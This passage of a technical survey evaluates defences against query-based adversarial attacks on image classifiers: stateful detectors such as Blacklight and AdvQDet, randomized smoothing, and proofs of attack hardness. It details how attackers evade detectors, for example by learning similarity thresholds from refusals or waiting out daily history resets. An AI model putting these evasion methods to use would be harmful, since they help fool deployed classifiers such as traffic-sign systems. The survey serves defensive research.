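however many queries it makes. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and s = 0.6, the limit is 0.2%. In the experiment, the usual tactic fooled the randomised version on 29.8% of photographs on the Wide ResNet-50. Steps must often have been larger than 0.6, or the starting gaps smaller than 6. Square Attack's first changes cover large parts of the image, so large early steps are likely. The bound also excludes the other three tactics.

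DLD makes the scores that customers receive less reliable. If the scores are logits and only two classes matter, a true gap of 4.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.99, but DLD returns a gap of 0.45, which corresponds to 0.61. For a slightly different photograph with a true gap of 4.4, DLD would return a probability of 0.99. An operator who wanted to combine DLD with output-probability abstention would have to apply the refusal threshold to the true scores, and an attacker could then learn some of what DLD hides from the refusals.

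### Refusing queries that resemble earlier ones

Blacklight, a system by Li and colleagues, refuses near-duplicates of earlier queries. On ImageNet, successive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than ordinary photographs are. Comparing one photograph with a million stored ones took 23 minutes, so the system compares short fingerprints instead. To make a fingerprint, it rounds the colour values, slides a window along them, and uses a one-way hash function and a secret random value to turn the contents of each window into a number. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint. Blacklight refuses a new image if it shares more than a set number of these with any earlier image.

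A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows of 20 values each. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of these windows, so usually at least 49 of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint stay the same. Without the secret value, an attacker can't calculate which changes would alter the fingerprint. Li and colleagues refuse individual queries instead of banning accounts, partly because a customer then loses only one answer to a false alarm. They report that refusing every detected query reduced attack success to 0%, with ε = 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries.

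That result survived the first adaptive attacks, which tried only one way of adapting. They altered each query at random so that it might no longer resemble the others. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that these attacks failed against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues then designed attacks that use the refusals to learn how similar two queries can be without being refused. They applied this idea to six existing attacks, two score-based and four label-only, and tested it on Blacklight and three similar defences. For the best of these attacks, success rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% against each defence, on several datasets. The defences ran throughout, including while the attacker was learning about them.

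Papers on three newer detectors then claimed a 0% success rate for Feng and colleagues' attack. QPA groups similar queries and checks each group as a whole. GWAD looks for patterns in the changes from one query to the next. AdvQDet compares images with a neural network trained to recognise altered copies, and answers a suspicious query with the stored label of the earlier image it most resembles. In 2026, Ali and colleagues re-tested all three. They said such a test should include the false-alarm rate, results in the ℓ∞ norm, repeated attempts with new random starts, several perturbation budgets, and an attack designed to avoid detection.

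The 0% claim held for the attack it referred to. AdvQDet missed only the first three of 700 queries, too few for the attacker to learn anything useful. Other attacks succeeded more often. Against QPA, Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images in the ℓ2 norm and on 32.5% in the ℓ∞ norm with its default settings. QPA's designers had tested nearly all their attacks in ℓ2. The table shows the most successful attack Ali and colleagues report in each setting, including one they designed to make successive queries look less alike. The QPA and AdvQDet tests used 200 ImageNet photographs, and the GWAD test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

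| Detector | ε in the last run | Runs per image | Cumulative attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 0.01 | 1 | 63.8 |
| GWAD | 0.05 | 1 | over 99 |
| QPA | 0.05 | 1 | 59.5 |
| QPA | 0.05 | 5 | 67.5 |
| QPA | 0.09 | 15 | 96.0 |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 1 | 21.0 |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0 |
| AdvQDet | 0.09 | 22 | 75.5 |

AdvQDet is clearly the strongest of the three. The 39% success rate at ε = 0.05 is far below the 100% that Square Attack reached on an undefended ResNet-50 at the same budget, although the networks may differ. The 75.5% is less informative about the detector. At ε = 0.09, a modified Square Attack that was not designed to evade detection also succeeded on 49% of photographs after 22 runs, even though AdvQDet flagged all but about two of the 700 queries in each run (99.7%). Many of these images must have been so easy to misclassify that a few dozen undetected queries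 were enough, which is a weakness of the classifier rather than the detector.

AdvQDet's false alarms may be a bigger problem. On a German traffic-sign dataset, the stricter of two settings wrongly matched 99.5% of the signs for a speed limit of 80 with images of other classes, and the looser one wrongly matched 72.6%. The AdvQDet paper hadn't reported its false-alarm rate. After a wrong match, a driver-assistance system could receive the stored label of a different sign. For this kind of detector, a false alarm is the equivalent of refusing a clean image, so a fair comparison has to set detectors to the same false-alarm rate, just as it sets thresholds to the same rate of clean refusals.

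### Defences that adapt too

An attacker who can study a fixed defence for long enough has an advantage, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues train both the attack and the defence by reinforcement learning, as players in a game. They reward the attack for getting closer to the original image and the defence for catching attack queries. When the defence flags a query as suspicious, it returns the second most likely class instead of refusing, so the attacker doesn't get a clear signal of detection.

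They ran two label-only attacks, BAGS and HopSkipJump, on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. All figures are percentage success rates on 100 images after 5,000 queries.

| Attack and defence | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Default attack, Blacklight | 0 | 15 |
| Trained attack, Blacklight | 98 | 78 |
| Default attack, new defence with a fixed threshold | 0 | 7 |
| Trained attack, new defence with a fixed threshold | 93 | 85 |
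| Attack trained against a defence that had finished learning | 30 | 2 |
| Both learning together, best case for the attack | 5 | 23 |

The paper's version of Blacklight failed even though it returned an ordinary label instead of a refusal, so hiding refusals doesn't protect such a detector. A fixed threshold failed almost as badly, whereas the learning defence kept most of its benefit with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The paper gives 23% as its worst case, but the equivalent figure on MNIST was 36%. An attack developed by Feng and colleagues also reached 50% with HopSkipJump when the defence had trained against a different attacker. The experiments included no ImageNet network, and a defence on a real service would have to learn from attackers it can't identify.

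Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also argue that a defence can stop HopSkipJump only if it sometimes gives an untrue answer and can treat the same image differently depending on earlier queries. Output-probability abstention ignores earlier queries, so it would fail by this argument. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because even a classifier without memory protects an image whose refusal band extends beyond the perturbation budget. The argument is more convincing for ordinary networks, where an image usually has confidently misclassified inputs close to it.

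### The value of making attacks expensive

Defenders reply that an attack that takes weeks is better than one that takes seconds, and that an operator can combine several imperfect defences. Ali and colleagues' results support the second point. When they added random cropping to AdvQDet, the attack success rate at ε = 0.05 fell from 21% to 11% in the first run and from 39% to 21.5% after ten runs. After 22 runs, with ε raised to 0.09, it fell from 75.5% to 49%. A stronger attack with up to 5,000 queries raised the first-run rate only from 11% to 17%. But their comparison doesn't include cropping alone, so it can't show how much the detector adds.

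The first point depends on how long a detector delays an attack. Blacklight and QPA clear their stored history about once a day to save space, so an attacker can stop when detected and wait for the next reset. The Blacklight paper calculates that even the fastest successful attack would then take about three years, and the QPA paper estimates 333 days. QPA's estimate is based on a first detection after 17.8 queries, so it implies an attack of roughly 6,000 queries. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack needs a median of only 11 queries on an undefended ResNet-50. If QPA took equally long to detect this attack, it would succeed on half of the images on the first day, before being detected.

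Ali and colleagues' 22 runs would take about three weeks with a daily reset, and up to 15,400 queries per image. That may deter someone who wants to get one image past a filter the same day. It is less of an obstacle to an attacker with many images, who can work on all of them at once because queries about one image don't resemble queries about another.

### Which gains survived

On ImageNet networks, DLD kept the largest measured gain. At ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries, attacks succeeded 59 to 66 percentage points less often than on the undefended networks. However, all four tactics were versions of one score-based attack, and according to its paper, DLD neither helps nor harms against attackers who use only labels. One such label-only attack, HopSkipJump, would probably succeed on more than half of the images at the same ε and number of queries, judging by its earlier results on an undefended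 ResNet-50. That is more than the best score-based attack achieved against DLD on any of the three networks. Gradient Confusion also kept a gain on a large transformer, but in a test of only 1,000 queries.

AdvQDet still gave a substantial benefit when the attacker knew of it, at ε = 0.05 over ten runs of 700 queries, and a larger one with random cropping. Ali and colleagues used only attacks that rely on the model's scores, and they leave label-only attacks on these detectors to later work. Blacklight lost its benefit, and linear AAA lost most of its benefit.

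The evidence for adversarial training at ε = 4/255 is better because it includes AutoAttack, which has full access to the weights. For output-probability abstention, the closest adaptive result is still the CIFAR-10 test in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, where the threshold did not protect the ordinary network from a mix of white-box and query attacks.

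## Whether the proofs apply to deep networks

The proofs that limit query attacks depend mainly on three assumptions. The codeword ensemble needs hidden components that don't share weaknesses, the query-complexity bound assumes that the attacker can't predict the decision boundary, and the nearest-neighbour theorem needs features that keep the classes far apart. The papers containing these proofs report tests on nothing larger than CIFAR-10. Experiments on ImageNet networks still provide evidence about the assumptions, although most had another purpose.

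### Hidden components that fail separately

The codeword proof assumes that a change chosen without knowledge of the secret coin tosses will often leave a hidden network's answer unchanged. Training the networks independently doesn't ensure this, because they still share many adversarial examples. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, call this one of the most surprising features of adversarial attacks, since different models could have had entirely different weaknesses. In RobustBlack's tests at ε = 4/255, 90% of adversarial images made on substitute models fooled an ordinary ResNet-50.

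The components of a codeword ensemble differ more than two ordinary ImageNet networks do, because each learns a different division of the classes. This may reduce the sharing, and the assumption held for most pairs of classes on CIFAR-10. Testing the assumption on ImageNet would take a lot of computation, because the earlier example needed about 500 networks to make the limit on attack success small.

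Gluch and colleagues also prove that shared weaknesses can belong to the task itself, in which case no choice of components removes them. They measure attackers and defenders by the size of the circuit each can run, which is roughly its number of elementary operations. For any classification task that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn, there is an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is 10¹⁸ operations, the weaker side has well under 10⁹.

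The theorem doesn't show which alternative holds for photographs. It also sets no perturbation budget, and a defence that meets its definition can be weak. At one setting of the parameters, a defence qualifies if it answers at most 54% of an attacker's inputs wrongly, or if it flags them at a rate that differs by 0.001 from its rate on natural inputs.

### A boundary that the attacker can't predict

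The bound in *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* depends on s. Training could produce many different classifiers, and s is the largest share of them on which any single perturbation rule succeeds. A transfer attack is such a rule and needs no queries to the target, so the share of classifiers on which it succeeds is a minimum value for s. The 90% on the ordinary ResNet-50 counts as success, since the theorem requires only half of what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve. If the same rule did as well on half of the networks that training could produce, the theorem would guarantee only that an attacker needs at least one query. This extrapolates from a single network, and the theorem covers only two-class problems, but it suggests that ordinary training doesn't make the boundary unpredictable enough for a useful bound.

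Adversarially trained networks look more promising. The best transfer or hybrid attack with ordinary substitutes fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 3.6% of images, while AutoAttack, with full access to the weights, fooled it on 43.8%. However, the theorem requires a limit on how well the best possible rule can do, and the failure of a few known rules doesn't establish one.

No experiment could establish that limit for a useful number of queries. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 networks and a given rule succeeds on none of them. With 95% confidence, the rule works on at most 0.3% of the networks that training could produce. Even if no better rule existed, that would support a guarantee of only about eight queries. A guarantee of 10,000 queries needs s to be below about 2^(−10,000), so an operator would have to build in the randomness, using at least 10,000 secret bits, and prove that every rule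 works for very few of the possible secrets. Generating the bits is easy, but the proof would have to account for the weaknesses that networks share whatever their secret.

### Features that keep the classes apart

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about refusing images whose features are unusual. Its method, SPADE, measures the distance in feature space from each training image to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to fit a distribution to the largest of these distances. The network classifies each new image as usual, but SPADE refuses the image if it lies so far from the training images of the chosen class that only a share τ of genuine members would lie further away.

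The theorem assumes that the features are K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size a in the image moves the features by at most K·a. Let W be the distance limit for the wrong class, and let B be the distance that a pair of images from the true class and the wrong class exceeds with probability 1 − τ. An attacker who starts from a training image can move the features by at most Kε and has to land within W of the wrong class, so Kε + W must be at least B. With probability at least 1 − τ, the classifier therefore refuses the altered image unless

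ε ≥ (B − W)/K

If B = 1.0, W = 0.6 and K = 1, the classifier refuses adversarial images with changes below 0.4. With K = 100, the limit drops to 0.004. (The printed theorem uses the true class's distance limit for W, but the refusal rule uses the limit for the class that the network has chosen.)

The bound has two weaknesses as a guarantee against query attacks. It covers only altered training images, whereas an attacker would normally start from a new image. The probability 1 − τ also applies to a random pair of images, but the attacker's search determines which image of the wrong class is nearest, so the attacker can look for unusually close pairs. Atienza and colleagues report a positive limit on ε in their experiments, which shows some separation between classes, but a positive limit can still be far below a normal perturbation budget.

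The attack tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, altered by a single gradient step with full access to the network. The step changed the image by 0.001 to 0.004, at most about one brightness level. The table compares SPADE with MSP, a form of output-probability abstention. The first results column gives the probability that the method scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

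| Dataset and method | Ranks attacked above clean (%) | Clean images refused when 95% of attacked ones are (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top probability | 82.0 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SPADE | 86.1 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-100, top probability | 83.5 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, SPADE | 84.5 | 52.7 |

At this level of protection, both methods refuse more than half of all clean images, so neither is close to usable. Quadrupling the size of the change barely affected SPADE's results, so SPADE may mostly be picking out images that were already unusual. Atienza and colleagues used ImageNet only to test whether SPADE recognises photographs from other datasets.

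### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee for ImageNet networks. It doesn't depend on hidden components or separated features, and it covers every attacker, including one who knows the weights. The operator adds random noise to many copies of the submitted image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes:

g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + δ) = c] is largest, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

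Here f is the original network and σ is the size of the noise. A small change to x barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the leading class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up wins p_B, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 1.16.

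Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so the vote is often wrong or close. One remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead left the network unchanged and cleaned each copy first, in *Black-box Smoothing*. They trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels, then trained it further so that the classifier would give the cleaned copy the same label as the original image. If the operator can't see the classifier's weights, another network stands in for it during this further training. The table gives a ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies up to the stated radius.

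| Classifier | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoiser, weights hidden | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| Denoiser, weights known | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Network trained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |

These 2020 figures are useful for small ℓ2 budgets. After 20,000 queries to an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump found adversarial images at a median distance of 0.84 from the originals, so with a budget of 1.0 it would succeed on more than half of the images. For 39% of images, the network trained on noise is provably safe from any attack with that budget. Its clean accuracy at that setting was 62%.

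The usual attack budgets are larger than the radii in the table. BlackboxBench allows an ℓ2 change of 3, twice the largest radius. The gap is wider for ℓ∞ budgets. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values equally, an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 allows just under one brightness level per value, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 4/255 allows four.

The number of copies needed depends on the radius, because the operator has to estimate p_A from a finite sample. If all n copies vote for the same class, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. To certify a radius of 3 with σ = 1, the operator would need about 5,100 copies, and noise that strong hides most of the picture. Each copy requires a full run of the network, or a separate paid query when the classifier belongs to someone else, as with the four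 commercial services to which Salman and colleagues applied their method. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, still list expensive answers and lower accuracy on ordinary images among the reasons why companies may avoid certified defences.

The classifier can also refuse to answer when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, a vote of 60 to 40 could easily come from two equally likely classes, so a classifier that allows one error in 1,000 would refuse. It would answer if 1,000 copies split 600 to 400, although the shares are the same. More copies can therefore resolve a refusal by making it clearer which class is more likely. A threshold on the network's output probability can give the opposite result from the vote. The network might choose the same class for every noisy copy with a probability of only 0.4, in which case the vote would give an answer but a threshold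 of 0.7 would refuse every copy. If the network instead alternated between two classes with a probability of 0.99 each time, the vote would be refused as too close, but every copy would pass the threshold.

Query attackers can also exploit sampling error. If each answer has a chance of up to 0.001 of naming the wrong class, 10,000 queries allow up to ten wrong answers on average, and the attacker needs only one. To keep the total chance below 1%, the operator would have to limit the chance of error to one in a million per answer. This would double the number of copies needed to certify the same radius with a unanimous vote.

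### Guarantees for the attacker

Some researchers have proved that certain attacks must succeed. Whether these proofs rule out a whole class of defences depends on their assumptions about the target.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, reverse the reasoning behind randomized smoothing. Their attacker looks for a cloud of noisy images of which at least a share p receive a wrong label. The attacker submits 50 images from the cloud and calculates a lower limit p_low on the share that the classifier gets wrong. The centre of the cloud can then move towards the original image by up to

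σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(p))

without the share falling below p. With σ = 0.025, p_low = 0.94 and p = 0.1, that is a step of 0.07. The attacker then submits another 50 images and repeats the process.

The randomness makes it hard to recognise that the queries are related. On a ResNet-18 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Blacklight detected none of this attack's queries but detected the ordinary attacks on at least 99.9% of images. One version of the attack lowered the network's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries, and a second version lowered it to zero with 603. Adding noise to the input or the logits hardly helped the defender.

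These attacks used very large perturbations, with an average ℓ2 change of 13.7 for the first version and 33.1 for the second. Noise with σ = 0.025 has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.7 on an image of this size, more than three times BlackboxBench's budget before the centre moves. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the change, and the search may end without finding a suitable cloud. In the main tests p was only 10%, so the certificate guaranteed one success in ten draws. The certificate therefore shows that Blacklight can fail when the attacker may change an image by any amount, but not that it fails within a normal budget. Hong and colleagues tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10 and didn't include refusal of low-confidence images among their four main defences. The theorem should extend to a fixed refusal rule if the attacker counts refusals as failures, because the argument works for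 any yes-or-no outcome.

Contract and Conquer promises success within a fixed number of rounds. The attacker first asks the target to label about 300 images similar to the original and trains a small surrogate network on the answers. In each round, the attacker finds an adversarial example z for the surrogate and submits it. If the target isn't fooled, the attacker adds z and its correct label to the training set, trains the surrogate again, and searches a smaller region around z. Once two successive examples are very close together, the surrogate can't label one correctly and the other wrongly, so the target must have made a mistake by then. The number of rounds is at most about

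ln(δγ/a) / ln(1/t)

where δ is the initial search radius, t is the factor by which the region shrinks, a is half the surrogate's smallest lead for the right class on its training images, and γ limits how fast its probabilities can change.

The proof assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within δ, this assumption eventually fails, because the target labels every submission correctly and the surrogate learns that label for the whole shrinking region. The lemma therefore can't show that a robust network is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov say the assumption can be verified in practice and leave weakening it to future work.

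The bound is also loose. If the surrogate's probabilities can change from 0 to 1 within 4/255, γ is about 64. With a = 0.1 and the paper's values of t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, the bound is about 436 rounds, but only 200 of the 500 queries remained after the initial labelling. In tests without defences, the attack nevertheless succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs against both ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The average ℓ∞ change ranged from 0.12 to 0.17, roughly two to three times the common budget of 0.05. Three of the four averages exceed 0.125, so some of the successful images must lie outside the stated initial search region.

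Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, show that the existence of an efficient attacker can help the defender. Their result covers families of two-class classifiers that are "properly compressible", which roughly means that a small number of training examples is enough to reconstruct a suitable member of the family. If a perfect attacker needs few queries for every classifier in such a family, a learner can train a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. The theorem limits the number of examples but not the training time, which could be impractically long, and it doesn't make any existing network robust.

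The contrapositive of the result is a kind of query hardness. If a compressible family can't be robustly learned from few examples, no perfect attacker can succeed with few queries on all of its members. This doesn't rule out an attacker who fails on one image in ten, or who struggles only with a few unusual classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues also describe simple families for which no finite number of black-box queries can certify robustness, so even a very long unsuccessful attack doesn't prove safety.

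### Why robust refusal implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that refusing to answer helps much. Suppose a classifier that can refuse is robust at distance ε on 90% of images. This means that, for each of these images, it labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or refuses each version within ε. Tramèr uses this classifier to build one that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least 90% of images.

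The new classifier returns the original's label when there is one. If the original rejects an image x̂, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that the original does label, and returns that label. When x̂ is within ε/2 of the clean image x, such an image always exists, because x itself is in range. Any x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the original never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the returned label is correct. The search can take an impractical amount of computation on a deep network, but it needs no more training data.

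Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known result without extra data was about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, and later attacks completely broke many of these defences. Extra computation might make such classifiers possible, but Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation.

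He also proves the converse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into one that refuses some images and is robust at ε. The new classifier answers only if every image within ε/2 of the submitted one would get the same label. Randomized smoothing can check this approximately, so refusal has a provable benefit on ImageNet. The network trained on noise has a certified accuracy of 52% at a radius of 0.5. If the operator refuses every image without a certificate of 0.5, no change of up to 1.0 can get those 52% of images misclassified, apart from sampling errors. Without refusals, the best figure in the table for 1.0 is 39%. Both figures count only images that the classifier answers correctly, so the gain doesn't come from leaving out difficult images. But the operator would refuse between 18% and 48% of clean images, and would have to certify every submission.

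Tramèr's argument need not apply to a query defence, because such a defence only has to make an attacker unlikely to find an adversarial example within the query budget. Adversarial examples can still exist near an image. The unlimited search in Tramèr's construction might return one of them, and the new classifier would then give a wrong answer even though the defence had met its goal. Tramèr notes that the reduction doesn't cover hardness results based on limited computation.

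Refusing to answer only partly avoids the proofs, however, because the argument also works with a limited search. Suppose m queries are always enough to find an answered image within ε/2 of a refused one. If the refusing classifier withstands q queries at distance ε, the always-answering classifier built from it withstands about q/m queries at ε/2. Otherwise, an attacker could run the same search and fool the refusing classifier within q queries. A refusal rule can therefore give much more protection only if answered images are hard to find from refused ones. That seems unlikely for a probability threshold on an ordinary network, because the refusal band is narrow.

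### What a useful theorem would have to show

A theorem for a defended ImageNet network should cover attackers who know the network's design, training data and defence, but not a secret k that the operator chose at random. Let F_k be the defended classifier and x an ordinary image of class y. For every such attacker with at most q queries, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers, the theorem should prove that

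P[some submitted x_i has ‖x_i − x‖ ≤ ε and F_k(x_i) is neither y nor ⊥] ≤ β

P[F_k(x) = ⊥] ≤ r

where the probabilities cover the choice of secret, the image and the attacker's random choices. The second line limits the clean refusal rate. A practical target might be q = 10,000, ε = 4/255 and r = 5%, with β well below the success rates of known attacks.

Transfer attacks set a lower bound on β. If a defence preserves every label of an ordinary ResNet-50, β must be at least 90%, the success rate that a transfer attack has already achieved. For β to be small, the theorem would have to start from a network on which transfer attacks rarely work, and adversarially trained networks come closest.

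The assumption should be simpler than the conclusion, so that other researchers can try to break it directly. One candidate is the codeword proof's assumption about individual hidden networks, with the failure probability δ measured on ImageNet against the best transfer attacks. The theorem would then have to show that the answers reveal too little about those networks to help an adaptive attacker, even at the edge of the refusal region.
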